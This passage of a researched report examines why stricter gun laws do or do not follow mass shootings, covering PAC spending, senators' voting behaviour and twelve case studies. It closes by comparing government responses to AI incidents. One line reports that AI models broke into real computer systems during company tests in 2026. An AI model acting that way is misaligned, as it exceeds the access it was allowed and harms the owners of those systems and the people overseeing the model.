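Fading attention could produce that result if one side lost interest faster than the other. Goss and Lacombe describe an older view of American gun politics in which outrage leads to demands for stricter laws, the gun lobby mobilises against them, and its supporters stay active after everyone else has moved on. The letters they studied fit this view until the mid-2000s, when letters favouring gun rights still outnumbered those favouring regulation by two or three to one. By about 2010 the balance had reversed. Most of the laws that Luca and colleagues counted date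 from the earlier period, so legislators who took up gun bills months after a shooting were probably hearing mainly from people who opposed new restrictions.

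## Campaign money and organised groups

Organised groups have members, staff and money all year round, so they can keep working after public interest in a shooting has faded and spend more when a shooting makes a new gun law more likely. When groups spend extra money or effort to block such a change, political scientists call it counter-mobilisation. Gun groups spend more on some congressional races after a fatal school shooting, but the sums appear to be small, and research has not shown that the money changes how members of Congress vote. There is better evidence for an older explanation, that popular gun restrictions fail because opponents act on their views more often than supporters do.

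### A committed minority

In 2012 the National Rifle Association (NRA) had three to four million members, while gun control groups had followers in the tens of thousands, according to Goss's *America's Missing Popular Movement for Gun Control*. The NRA offered members magazines, shooting facilities and company as well as politics, and gun control groups had nothing similar. Charitable foundations were wary of the cause and could not legally fund election campaigning. The big women's federations, which had called for gun control in the 1930s, had shrunk. Early campaigners also lobbied for handgun bans before building local support, which provoked gun owners and made it easier for the NRA to refuse any compromise.

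The two sides were just as unequal in money. BMSG, a media research group, reports in *The Gun Control Movement Has Found Its Voice* (2000) that the NRA's political action committee (PAC), which raises and spends election money, gave about $1.6 million to congressional candidates in 1998. Handgun Control, a leading gun-control group, gave $213,984 that year.

Shootings have slowly narrowed this gap. Goss studied nearly 50 gun control groups founded in the 1990s and found that 60% began in direct response to a shooting involving young people. Gun control groups still spent very little on congressional campaigns until the 2014 elections, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Gun Money Predicts Congressional Voting Better Than Party Alone* (2022). By then Gabrielle Giffords had set up a PAC to oppose the NRA. A shooting can therefore affect gun politics years later through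 the groups people start in response, and studies that count laws for only a year or two afterwards will miss this.

Schuman and Presser (1981), in *Attitude-action Connection and the Issue of Gun Control*, found in a national survey that supporters of gun permits felt slightly more strongly about the issue than opponents. Opponents, however, were more likely to have written to a public official or given money to a group. Schuman later compared answers from 1978 and 2011, and Washington Monthly reports that the gap in letters and donations had grown. In the later survey, 13% of people who opposed permits had done both, according to Contexts' *The Gun Control Paradox*. Schuman expected opponents to be more willing to act again if a group such as the NRA contacted them. If so, the NRA's huge membership matters partly because the group can ask its members to write or donate.

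Politicians seem to respond to small groups of voters who care most about a single issue. *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) considers a senator who favours gun control and represents a state where most voters agree but few of them base their vote on it. A smaller group will vote against anyone who restricts guns. Early in a six-year term, the senator can ignore that group with little risk. Close to an election, it may be safer to vote with it. A senator who is retiring or holds a safe seat has no reason to switch.

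Senate terms are staggered, so about a third of senators are in the last two years of their terms at any time. Bouton and colleagues found that Democrats at that stage were 7.0 to 8.5 percentage points more likely than other Democrats to vote for gun rights. The difference was about 10 points when they compared the same senator's votes at different times. Republicans did not change as elections approached, and neither did Democrats who were retiring or had won by a very wide margin. The shift occurred in states with a middling number of gun-magazine subscribers, where gun voters were numerous enough to threaten a Democrat but too few to win the senator's vote every time. Tom Harkin of Iowa cast 11 votes on guns in the data. He sided with gun rights only in 2008, in the one vote that fell in the last two years of a term.

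The same test on other issues supports the explanation. Senators did not shift on abortion, where both sides have committed voters. On the environment, where most committed voters favour protection, Republicans became slightly more likely to vote for regulation as elections approached.

A shooting in a legislator's own district does not shift gun votes, but the Senate results suggest that fear of losing an election can, and that this fear has mostly pushed senators towards gun rights. Bouton and colleagues doubt that money is the main reason, because gun groups spend so little. Lobbying on guns cost about 2% as much as lobbying by finance and insurance.

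### Spending after school shootings

The most direct evidence on money comes from *School Shootings and the Strategic Contributions of Gun Policy PACs* (Baldwin, Iwasaki and Donohue, 2026). It uses difference-in-differences to estimate how fatal shootings at primary and secondary schools since 2000 affected monthly PAC contributions in US House districts.

After a fatal school shooting, pro-gun PACs contributed 31% more and gun safety PACs 20% more. The increases were concentrated in districts where the winning margin had been five percentage points or less. When the shooting happened within two months of Election Day, pro-gun contributions rose 2,820% and gun safety contributions 917%. Neither side's contributions changed significantly after non-fatal school shootings or after mass shootings in general.

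Gun safety PACs began to respond as quickly as pro-gun groups only after the Parkland shooting in 2018, Iwasaki says in Stanford University's *Study examines PAC contributions after school shootings*. In the closest districts, both sides now spend at nearly the same scale and at the same time.

The 2025 working paper by Baldwin and colleagues covers only pro-gun PACs. It includes 503 fatal school shootings and treats a district as affected for 24 months after each one. Its "contributions" include both a PAC's donations to a candidate, which are limited to $5,000 per election, and the PAC's spending on its own campaigning for that candidate, which is unlimited if the two do not coordinate. The main analysis counts only totals of at least $10,000 a month, so it mostly measures independent campaigning.

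The working paper's average increase of about 30% shrank in one check but remained in several. Spending in the two groups of districts had moved in parallel for 18 months before the shootings. Allowing each state its own trend reduced the increase to between 15% and 20%, but it was still statistically significant. A similar check removed the large swings in studies of election results.

Most of the shootings in close districts were not mass shootings. About 80% of the fatal ones killed exactly one person, and those produced a 40% increase. Shootings that killed two or more people had no detectable effect, but there were too few to conclude much.

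The working paper's evidence that PACs ignored mass shootings is also weak. Estimates using three databases of mass shootings show increases of between 1% and 7%, none of them significant. But with the Violence Project's database, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 23% to a rise of 38%, so PACs could have responded to mass shootings just as much as to school shootings. Only 132 monthly observations in close districts followed a mass shooting in that database, and a Democrat held the seat in 126 of them. The evidence on non-fatal school shootings is stronger, because the upper end of the interval is a rise of 21%.

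A shooting in the last four months before an election raised pro-gun contributions by about 600%. An earlier shooting raised them by about 5%, which is indistinguishable from zero. This makes sense if attention fades as fast as the search data suggest, since a PAC has little reason to defend a candidate against anger that voters will have forgotten by November.

### What the percentages mean in dollars

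An increase of 2,820% multiplies spending by about 29, so the dollar amount depends on the starting level. If pro-gun PACs would otherwise have spent an average of $500 a month in a district, they would now spend about $14,600, which is less than the total that three PACs could legally give the candidate directly. If they would otherwise have spent $50,000, they would now spend nearly $1.5 million.

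The working paper's figures suggest that the true amounts are nearer the small end. It estimates that a fatal school shooting added 0.026 large contributions per district per month. The analysis includes 268 district-months in the two years after a shooting, so the total is:

268 × 0.026 ≈ 7 extra large contributions in 25 years.

The method of calculation also inflates the percentages. The study measures the logarithm of dollars, a common way to estimate percentage changes. But in most months PACs make no contributions this large in a given district, and zero has no logarithm. Researchers usually get round this by adding $1 to every total. The working paper appears to have done the same, because the effect on the logarithm of dollars is about ten times the effect on the number of contributions in nearly every version. This would happen if a month without a large contribution counted as 0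 and a month with one counted as about 10, roughly the logarithm of $25,000. Seven contributions of that size would total $175,000, though a few very large ones could push the true total much higher.

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that without a shooting, PACs spend $25,000 in one month out of ten and nothing in the others, and that after a shooting they spend $25,000 in four months out of ten. Average spending rises from $2,500 to $10,000 a month, an increase of 300%. The average logarithm rises from about 1.0 to about 4.05, and converting that difference back into a percentage gives:

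exp(4.05 − 1.01) − 1 ≈ 20, or an increase of about 2,000%.

The result also depends on the unit of money. If the researchers had measured spending in thousands of dollars before adding 1, the average increase would have come out at about 9% instead of 30%. The published study has the same kind of design and nearly the same average for pro-gun PACs, so these problems probably apply to it too. The number of contributions also rose, which suggests that the response was real, but the percentages are a poor measure of how much money PACs spent.

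The figures for shootings just before an election are especially uncertain. Close races made up about 6% of House elections, so around 30 of the 503 shootings probably happened in close districts. If those shootings were spread evenly over the two-year election cycle, only two or three fell in the last two months. Standard errors are unreliable when so few places are affected, and even the reported uncertainty is large. The working paper put the increase for pro-gun PACs at 1,730%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 600% to 4,700%.

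That interval easily includes the 2,820% in the published version. The published abstract does not explain why the estimate rose, but with so few shootings, small changes to the data or the model could have raised it. The estimate for gun safety PACs changed even more, from the nearly 4,000% Baldwin gave in September 2025 in Stanford Law School's *Guns, Money, and Mass Shootings* (2025) to 917% in the version published five months later.

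### Whether the money changes votes

Baldwin and colleagues conclude that PACs use contributions to blunt public pressure, and that this helps explain why Congress does not pass popular gun measures. Baldwin and Iwasaki told The Stanford Daily (*Pro-gun groups spend big in elections after school shootings, researchers find*, 2026) that one of their main aims was to show that the pro-gun lobby had prevented federal action.

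The study's comparison of districts is a good way to find out whether shootings cause spending, but it cannot show what the spending causes. The working paper acknowledges this and leaves to later research whether members who received the money changed how they voted.

The published study found no measurable effect on election results in the close districts. Baldwin and colleagues attribute this to the two sides' spending cancelling out, which Baldwin argues favours the gun lobby because it leaves the law as it is. But the result would look the same if the extra money was too small to matter, or if the shooting had never changed any votes. Hassell and Holbein's county results support the last explanation, because they show no clear swing even though most counties are in districts where PACs did not increase their spending. If voters there did not punish anyone, the money is not needed to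 explain why voters in close districts didn't either.

Because of where the money went, it also cannot explain much of the record. The Senate rejected wider background checks in 2013, but the working paper found no increase in contributions to Senate candidates after school shootings. It found none for governors or state attorneys general either, and it did not examine state legislative races, though state legislatures pass most gun laws.

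The Institute for New Economic Thinking examined the link between contributions and votes more directly. It analysed 14 votes on guns in Congress and tried to predict each member's vote from the money that 22 gun-related PACs had given that member between 2008 and 2020. It tested the model on members it had left out when fitting it. The model got about seven more votes right in each House roll call, and three more in each Senate one, than assuming that everyone votes with their party. A Democrat who had taken any NRA money was about four times as likely to vote for gun rights as one who had taken none, and a Democrat who had taken at least $10,000 was ten times as likely.

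The NRA may be giving money to Democrats who already agree with it. A Democrat from a rural district with many gun owners would probably vote for gun rights without the money, and would also be a sensible candidate for the NRA to support. The timing does not rule this out, because the analysis adds up contributions over 12 years and at least one of the votes was in 2015, so some of the money may have arrived after the vote. The data are even less informative about Republicans, since only 11 in the sample had received nothing from the NRA. Donohue mentions that studies of election results have a similar problem, because donors like to back candidates they expect to win.

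Extra money after a shooting could still matter by stopping a nervous ally from changing sides, which is what Baldwin means by "policy insurance". That would be hard to detect, because a legislator kept loyal by the money would have the same voting record as one who was never going to change. A better test would compare members who received extra money after a shooting with similar members who did not.

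Donohue argues that conviction alone does not explain the opposition to gun control. Because about 80% of NRA members support universal background checks, Donohue concludes that gun sellers' economic interests must be keeping Congress from passing them. The figure does show that the NRA's position differs from what most of its members say they want. But the members who write letters and choose candidates because of guns may be mostly those who oppose background checks. Politicians would then have reason to fear them even if gun sellers gave no money.

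Both sources of pressure may have weakened. Baldwin says that legal problems have cut the NRA's campaign spending and that smaller groups, such as Gun Owners of America, now spend more. Giffords' *The Gun Lobby's Influence Over GOP Nominating Contests Has Collapsed* (2026) says that gun groups can no longer defeat Republicans in primaries, though Giffords is trying to persuade Republicans to defy those groups. In 2022 Chris Jacobs, a Republican congressman from New York, lost his party's support after endorsing a ban on assault weapons. The Institute for New Economic Thinking blames the party rather than voters, and the Republican legislator in California described similar pressure.

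Companies outside the gun industry also react to shootings, but in the opposite direction. Baldwin, Iwasaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Political Ties*, found that corporate PACs cut their contributions to Republicans in close districts by about 70% after a fatal school shooting. They did not give more to Democrats, and their contributions to Republicans returned to normal within nine months.

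## Cases in which stricter gun laws did or did not follow

Averages across fifty states don't show how a particular shooting led to a particular law, so the table below covers twelve individual cases. Death counts exclude the gunman, and times are measured from the shooting to the main law or agreement made in response.

| Shooting | Killed | In power | Time to law | What it did | Prepared beforehand |
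|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut Lottery, March 1998 | 4 | Democratic legislature, Republican governor | 15 months | Let police seize guns from dangerous people | Little, as no state had such a law |
| Sandy Hook, December 2012 | 26 | Democrats | 111 days | Wider assault weapons ban, magazine limit, more checks | 1993 ban, failed 2011 magazine bill |
| Parkland, February 2018 | 17 | Republicans | 23 days | Higher buying age, red flag orders, armed school staff | Democrats' red flag bill |
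| Buffalo and Uvalde, May 2022 (Congress) | 31 | Democrats, with a 50–50 Senate | 32 days after Uvalde | Extra checks on buyers under 21, money for states | Stalled background check bills |
| Port Arthur, Australia, April 1996 | 35 | Conservatives | 12 days | Ban on most semi-automatics, registration, buyback | 1990 national report |
| Christchurch, New Zealand, March 2019 | 51 | Labour-led coalition | 26 days | Ban on most semi-automatics, buyback | 1997 review |
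| Bondi Beach, Australia, December 2025 | 15 | Labor | 37 days | Buyback, background and import checks | The 1996 buyback as a model |
| Santa Fe, Texas, May 2018 | 10 | Republicans | About a year | More armed school staff | Existing marshal programme |
| Uvalde, May 2022 (Texas) | 21 | Republicans | About a year | Armed officers in schools | Existing school security schemes |
| Nashville, March 2023 | 6 | Republicans | 13 months | Let school staff carry handguns | Bill filed before the shooting |
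| Minneapolis church, August 2025 | 2 | Split | None so far | | Several bans and a red flag law to build on |
| Bend, Oregon, October 2026 | 4 | Democrats | None so far | | 2022 ballot measure, held up in court |

The Minneapolis shooting falls short of the four-death definition, but it wounded more than twenty people and dominated the state's politics for a year.

### Connecticut

In March 1998 an accountant at the Connecticut Lottery killed four of its executives. The following year the legislature passed the first of what are now called red flag laws. It allowed police to take guns from someone who had committed no crime if a judge agreed that the person posed an imminent danger. The Columbine shooting happened while legislators were still considering the bill, so it is unclear how much each event contributed.

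Another shooting later seems to have increased the law's effect. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) describes a study which estimated that the law reduced gun suicides by 2% at first and by 14% after the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting. Police had rarely used the law before then. Counts of new laws don't include responses like this one, in which an existing law is used more.

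The 2013 law came much faster. It added more than a hundred models to the state's list of banned assault weapons, stopped sales of magazines holding more than ten rounds, and required background checks for all gun sales. Most of these ideas were not new. The assault weapons ban dated from 1993, and a bill against large magazines had failed in 2011 after gun owners turned out in large numbers to oppose it. Advocates had a bill ready, and Democrats held the governorship and both chambers, which is close to the situation Kingdon describes.

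### Florida

Republicans had run Florida for nearly two decades when a former student killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland. Governor Rick Scott signed a gun law 23 days later. It raised the minimum age for buying rifles and shotguns from 18 to 21, extended the waiting period to those guns, banned bump stocks and created red flag orders. It also let sheriffs train school staff, but not most classroom teachers, to carry guns.

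Florida's law is cited on both sides of the argument about what follows shootings. UCLA Anderson Review lists it as a case of Republicans loosening gun laws, while the Post, in an analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, counted Florida among the states that tightened theirs. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. Under the coding scheme that Luca and colleagues used, the law would count as "both" and drop out of the comparison of tightening with loosening. The state House passed the bill by 67 to 50, with most Democrats voting against it, many of them because of its provision for armed staff.

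Several things favoured a quick law. The legislature was in session, with three weeks left. Students from the school were lobbying in the state capital within a week, and the families of all 17 victims endorsed the bill. Democrats had already filed a red flag bill, though it had made no progress. Scott was also about to run for the US Senate. It is unclear which of these factors, if any, was decisive.

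A shooting can also persuade people to support looser gun laws. Bob Gualtieri, the sheriff who led the state's inquiry into the shooting, had opposed arming teachers. He changed his mind after studying the attack, in which the gunman stopped to reload five times, because he thought an armed teacher could have used those pauses. In 2019 the legislature loosened the law by opening the programme to classroom teachers.

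The restrictions have survived so far. The National Rifle Association sued over the age limit on the day Scott signed the law, and a federal appeals court upheld the limit in 2025. The Florida House voted to lower the age in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but the Senate did not pass the bills.

### Congress in 2022

Congress had far less room to act than Connecticut. Democrats controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency, but a bill needed at least ten Republican votes to pass the Senate. Fifteen Republican senators voted with Democrats a month after the Uvalde shooting, though Poliquin had written just after it that doing so would put them out of step with the voters they relied on.

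The bill had to be narrow to pass the Senate. The House had passed background check bills in 2021, and after Uvalde it voted to raise the minimum age for buying semi-automatic rifles, but neither proposal got through the Senate. A small group of senators instead wrote a bill that required extra checks on buyers under 21, widened the ban on gun ownership for people convicted of domestic violence, and gave states money for mental health care and red flag programmes.

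Of the 15 Republicans, four were retiring and only two faced voters that year, which suggests that the Republicans who broke ranks were mostly the ones who risked least politically. This resembles the finding by Bouton and colleagues that senators are more cautious about guns when an election is near, although in their data only Democrats behaved that way.

### Australia and New Zealand

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia's states make most gun law, so the prime minister, John Howard, needed all of them to agree to any national change. They agreed 12 days after the shooting. The resulting National Firearms Agreement banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, required owners to register every gun and to show a genuine reason for having one, and led to a buyback of about 650,000 guns. The states then spent more than a year putting the agreement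 into law.

Howard led a conservative coalition with many rural voters, the people most likely to object. The Labor opposition supported him, and his coalition governed every state except New South Wales. He also threatened a referendum to give the federal government power over gun law, and he paid for the buyback with a one-off tax. A national committee on violence had recommended much of the package in 1990.

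New Zealand moved almost as fast after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Twenty-six days after the shooting, Parliament voted 119 to 1 to ban most semi-automatic guns. Parliament has a single chamber, no court can strike down its laws, and the conservative opposition backed the government. A 1997 government review had proposed similar restrictions, but successive governments had not adopted them.

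Canada has also tightened its gun laws after massacres, at very different speeds. According to Langmann (2023), in *Mass homicide by firearm in Canada*, the 1989 killings at Montreal's École Polytechnique led to a 1991 law that came into force between 1992 and 1994. After the Nova Scotia shooting of April 2020, the government took less than two weeks to ban several types of gun by regulation, including those the killer used. Langmann found no fall in mass killings attributable to the earlier Canadian laws.

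### Bondi Beach, thirty years after Port Arthur

The most useful comparison is of Australia at different times. On 14 December 2025, two attackers shot and killed 15 people at a Hanukkah festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney. One of the gunmen, Sajid Akram, legally owned six guns.

The federal response reached parliament at least as quickly as the one in 1996. The government first put gun control and hate speech into a single bill, but split it when both the conservative opposition and the Greens said they would vote against it, as The Star (2026) reported. The record in Parliament of Australia's *Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism (Firearms and Customs Laws) Bill 2026* (2026) shows that the gun bill passed every stage in both houses on a single day, 20 January 2026. The bill set up a national buyback, brought intelligence agencies into background checks and tightened import rules.

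Australia's lower house passed the gun bill by 96 votes to 45, according to Newswav's *Australian parliament backs sweeping gun buyback and tighter licence laws*. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the gunmen would have held no guns under the new rules. Birkland predicts this argument, in which supporters of a policy blame the disaster on its absence. An opposition speaker said the bill showed contempt for the country's million gun owners. The Greens supplied the votes to pass it in the Senate, as Arab News' *Australia passes tougher laws on guns, hate crimes after Bondi shooting* (2026) reported, while the Liberals supported only the hate speech law.

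The states and territories were a harder obstacle. Michael West Media's *Trigger pulled on gun buyback as laws pass parliament* (2026), published the day the legislation passed, called it hastily written and noted that they stood in the way of the buyback. By August the national scheme had stalled over who would pay and how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026). New South Wales, where the attack happened, limited most owners to four guns and joined the buyback that month, splitting the cost equally with the federal government. The Australian Capital Territory held out for better terms and joined after the federal government agreed to pay 75% of the main costs, according to Xinhua's *Australian capital joins gun buyback scheme* (2026).

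No other state or territory has joined. The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026) attributes the refusals to conservative governments in Queensland, Tasmania and the Northern Territory. The Point's *Public health experts warn Australia's patchwork gun laws put communities at risk* (2026) gives a longer list that includes Victoria and South Australia. Labor governed both states at the time of the attack, so party alone does not explain the refusals. Queensland's premier cited the cost. The Point also reports that Western Australia had already run its own buyback in 2024 and that Tasmania is pursuing a separate scheme.

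Even in New South Wales, agreement has weakened. In September the state opposition proposed halting the buyback and reviewing the new limits, according to The Queenslander's *Gun debate fires up with reload on buyback pushback* (2026). The buyback still opened on 2 November and could collect up to 274,000 guns.

Australia had no constitutional right to own guns in 1996 or 2026, and the states held the same powers, but the politics differed. In 1996 a conservative prime minister asked mostly conservative states to accept restrictions, and the opposition agreed with him. In 2026 a Labor government asked a divided set of states to share the cost of a programme that the federal opposition had voted against. There was also less left to ban in 2026, because Australia had already passed strict laws after Port Arthur.

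### Texas and Tennessee

The Texas legislature normally meets for five months every other year, so after the Santa Fe High School shooting in May 2018 it had no regular session until January 2019. Governor Greg Abbott asked legislators to consider red flag orders but soon dropped the idea when other Republicans objected. The legislature expanded the programme for arming school staff instead.

After the 2022 Uvalde shooting, families of the victims spent the 2023 session of the Texas legislature lobbying for a higher minimum age for buying semi-automatic rifles. Their bill got through a committee with two Republican votes but never reached the House floor. Governor Greg Abbott had already said that courts would find such a limit unconstitutional. The legislature instead required an armed officer at every school, and in 2025 it banned red flag orders.

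In Tennessee, a governor failed to persuade his own party to tighten gun laws after a mass shooting. In March 2023 a former pupil killed three children and three adults at the Covenant School in Nashville. Governor Bill Lee, a Republican whose wife had lost a friend in the attack, asked for what amounted to a red flag law. Parents from the school, many of them conservative, lobbied for it. Lee called a special session for that August, but the Republican supermajority ended it without voting on his proposal. The following April the legislature passed a bill allowing teachers and other staff to carry concealed handguns at school. A Republican had filed that bill before the shooting.

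Supporters of these laws regarded them as protection. Ryan Williams, who sponsored the Tennessee bill, told the House that "you're creating a deterrent". Supporters were particularly concerned about rural schools, because police may take a long time to arrive and some districts cannot hire a full-time officer. They also argued that a sign banning guns stops only people who are willing to obey it. Opponents of red flag orders object on due process grounds that a judge can take away a constitutional right from someone who has committed no crime, sometimes before that person has had a chance to reply. Some Republicans doubt that restrictions work at all. Ted Cruz said after Uvalde that gun control "doesn't prevent crime".

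People made these arguments long before any of these shootings. Legislators in both states used the attack as a reason to pass laws they already favoured, as one would expect from the voting records that Chen and colleagues studied.

### Minnesota, Virginia and Oregon

On 27 August 2025 a gunman fired through the windows of the Annunciation Church in Minneapolis during a school Mass, killing two children. More than a year later, Minnesota has not passed a new gun law, because Democrats had only a one-seat majority in the state Senate and the House was tied at 67 to 67.

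The fullest account of what happened next is *What they tried in 2026, they will try again in 2027* (2026), by the Minnesota Gun Owners Caucus, which opposed the legislation. It describes an omnibus bill, SF 4067, that passed the Senate 34 to 33 in May 2026. The bill would have banned dealers from selling many semi-automatic rifles and any magazine holding more than 17 rounds, required current owners to register theirs, and expanded red flag orders. The House never voted on the bill, which every Republican there opposed.

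Democrats won both chambers and the governorship in November 2026, and the governor-elect, Amy Klobuchar, said the next day that the bill "is going to get passed". During the campaign, parents of one of the children killed had publicly accused the Republican candidate of lying to them (CBS News, *Parents of girl killed in Annunciation shooting claim GOP gubernatorial candidate lied*, 2026). A second mass shooting in Minneapolis, in September 2026, had also renewed the push to widen the red flag law (Hoggard, *Minneapolis shooting renews push to expand Minnesota's red flag law*, 2026). The new Speaker plans to introduce the bans when the session opens on 12 January. If they pass, a study that covers only the first year after the church shooting will miss them.

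Something similar happened earlier in Virginia. A gunman killed 12 people in Virginia Beach in May 2019, and the Republican majority ended a special session on guns after about 90 minutes. Democrats won the legislature that November with funding from Everytown, and in 2020 they passed background checks for all gun sales and a red flag law. The shooting may have helped them win, but Virginia had been moving towards the Democrats for years. In both states, the law depended far more on the election than on how many legislators the shooting persuaded.

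One party's full control of a state government does not always produce quick action. In October 2026 a 16-year-old killed three students and a teacher at Silver Rail Elementary School in Bend, Oregon. The state already had some of the strictest gun laws in the country, and Democrats controlled its government. The Democratic governor, Tina Kotek, said it was too soon to debate gun laws, according to OPB's *Kotek says focus is on families after Bend school shooting* (2026). Edwards (2026), in *After Bend Shooting, Gun Control Groups Demand Action*, an article on a gun-rights site, noted that Democrats were putting off the talks that campaigners wanted. Kotek made her remark about two weeks before an election that polls suggested could be close.

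The state's last big gun law was also still in court. In November 2022, Oregon voters approved Measure 114, which requires a permit to buy a gun and bans the sale of magazines holding more than ten rounds. Volunteers had gathered many of the signatures for it in the weeks after Uvalde. Opponents sued, and it took until 3 December 2026 for the state's Supreme Court to uphold most of the measure (Nanguneri, 2026, *Oregon Supreme Court largely upholds voter-approved 2022 gun law*). The court struck out only a provision on gun safety classes (Madsen, 2026, *Oregon Supreme Court Upholds Most of Measure 114*). Campaigners plan to ask for more in the 2027 session. It is too early to say what Bend will lead to.

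### Conditions that might matter

Five conditions recur in these cases: one party or coalition in full control, a proposal ready, organised survivors, few points at which someone can block a law, and no constitutional right at stake. Some are better than others at distinguishing the cases in which stricter laws followed from those in which they did not.

Full control by one party predicts that a legislature will act, but it is of little use in predicting whether the legislature will tighten or loosen gun laws. Texas and Tennessee had full control and loosened their laws, while Connecticut had it in 2013 and tightened its own. Minnesota lacked full control and passed no law, though Congress passed a modest one without having full control in practice.

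Having a proposal ready seems nearly necessary for passing a stricter gun law, though Connecticut passed one in 1999 without it, after taking 15 months. A ready proposal does not predict success, however, because the failed efforts usually had one too. In Tennessee, the legislature chose a bill to arm teachers over the governor's plan for court orders. Organised campaigning by survivors is no better a predictor. The Parkland students won stricter laws, while families from Uvalde and the Covenant School worked at least as hard and did not.

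Blocking points do seem to matter, mostly by slowing or shrinking laws. New Zealand had almost none. The Senate's 60-vote threshold shrank the 2022 federal law, the Australian states have stalled the Bondi buyback, and Oregon's courts held up a law for four years. In the United States, the constitutional right to bear arms is another blocking point, and it gives opponents a respectable reason to vote no. That right cannot fully explain why laws stall or shrink, since the Bondi buyback stalled in a country without such a right, and courts upheld the main parts of Florida's and Oregon's laws.

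Support from the side that usually resists gun laws is a sixth condition, and it may be more important than the others. Howard led the party of rural gun owners, New Zealand's conservatives voted for the ban, Florida's law came from Republicans, and 15 Republican senators voted for the 2022 act. Where that side stayed united, as in Minnesota's House and Tennessee's legislature, restrictions failed. But this is partly true by definition, because a law that needs opponents' votes cannot pass without them. It also doesn't explain why Howard and Scott supported restrictions when Abbott did not.

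A dozen cases also cannot settle the matter, because five yes-or-no conditions make 32 possible combinations, and most of those do not occur here. Worse, the cases are here because of how they ended. People remember Port Arthur and Parkland because laws followed, and remember Uvalde and Nashville partly because so many expected a law and none came. Most of the 169 shootings in Luca and colleagues' data appear in no such list. Some of them probably had a majority in full control, a draft bill and grieving families, and still led to no new law, but a set of famous cases would not show that.

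In every state described here except Florida, new gun laws matched the party controlling the legislature, with Democrats tightening and Republicans loosening. Florida's Republican legislature did both after the Parkland shooting, restricting gun sales and providing for armed school staff. It is hard to conclude much from this exception, because the same party and governor were in charge in June 2016, when no gun law followed the Pulse nightclub shooting. The victims' race and the talk of terrorism may have mattered, but the legislature had also adjourned for the year, and Governor Rick Scott was not yet running for the Senate. Any of these differences could explain why the outcomes differed, and two cases are too few to show which one did.

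## Laws and government action after AI incidents

Governments have responded to several AI incidents by adding rules. In the United States, the binding rules mostly cover deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video of real people) and chatbots that children use. The incidents that look most like a warning shot came to light in the summer of 2026, when three companies admitted that their AI models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The federal government responded to those incidents with voluntary commitments.

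Every response in the table tightened the rules, at least on paper.

| Incident | Harm | Main response | Already under way | In power | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Biden call, January 2024 | Thousands of voters told not to vote in a primary | Federal ruling after 18 days, two New Hampshire laws that summer | Federal inquiry, both state bills | Democrats (federal agency), Republicans (state) | Yes |
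| Sexual deepfakes, from October 2023 | Fake nude images of schoolgirls and celebrities | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | State laws on real intimate images | Republicans | Yes |
| Suicides of teenage chatbot users, 2024–25 | Several deaths | California's SB 243, October 2025 | Bill from January 2025, after the first big lawsuit | Democrats | Yes |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, February 2026 | 8 killed, 27 wounded | Canada's Bill C-34, June 2026 | 2024 online harms bill without chatbot rules | Liberals | Not yet passed |
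| Break-ins during tests, disclosed July–September 2026 | Unauthorised access to real systems | White House accord, September 2026 | State laws on advanced AI | Republicans | No |

### The fake Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in which a voice like President Biden's told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician to clone the voice with AI software. Kramer later said he had wanted to show how dangerous the technology was and to get it regulated, which would make the call a deliberate warning shot. But he had also been working for one of Biden's rivals, whose campaign said it knew nothing about the call, so he had reason to claim that motive.

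The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone calls, ruled 18 days later that a 1991 law restricting robocalls with an "artificial" voice also covers AI-generated voices. Democrats had the majority on the commission, but the vote was unanimous. The commission could move this fast because it was interpreting an existing law and had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls two months before the call.

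New Hampshire passed two laws that summer. One made it a crime to use a deepfake to damage someone's reputation or finances, and the other required political advertisements to disclose deceptive AI content. Republicans held both chambers and the governorship. Legislators had filed both bills before the call, so the call at most helped them pass.

The robocall's effect on laws in other states is also uncertain. Five states had laws on election deepfakes at the start of 2024, and about fifteen more passed one during the year, including Republican-led Florida and Alabama and Democratic-led New York and Colorado. The robocall probably helped, but 2024 was also a presidential election year, and tools for faking voices and pictures had recently become cheap and easy to use. News of the call reached every state at once, so there is no unaffected state for comparison. Sandy Hook's effect on gun laws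 outside Connecticut is hard to measure for the same reason.

Enforcing the new rules has been harder than passing them. The commission fined Kramer $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of every criminal charge in June 2025. That August a federal judge ruled against two California laws on election deepfakes, one because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post and the other on free speech grounds.

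### Sexual deepfakes

In October 2023, boys at schools in New Jersey and Texas used AI tools to make nude images of girls they knew. Three months later, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, and tens of millions of people saw one post before the company removed it. Two of the girls from the school cases and their mothers lobbied Congress for a law.

Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had said after Uvalde that gun control doesn't prevent crime, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024 with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The Senate passed the bill that December, but the House did not vote on it before the term ended. In the next Congress, which Republicans controlled, the House passed it 409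 to 2. President Trump signed it in May 2025, 19 months after the incidents at the schools.

The law took nineteen months, compared with the month Congress took after Uvalde, but it passed by an unusually wide margin for a law that restricts technology companies. This was probably partly because nearly every state already punished people who shared real intimate images without consent, so the bill extended a rule that few politicians opposed. But civil liberties groups objected that platforms would delete lawful material to meet the deadline.

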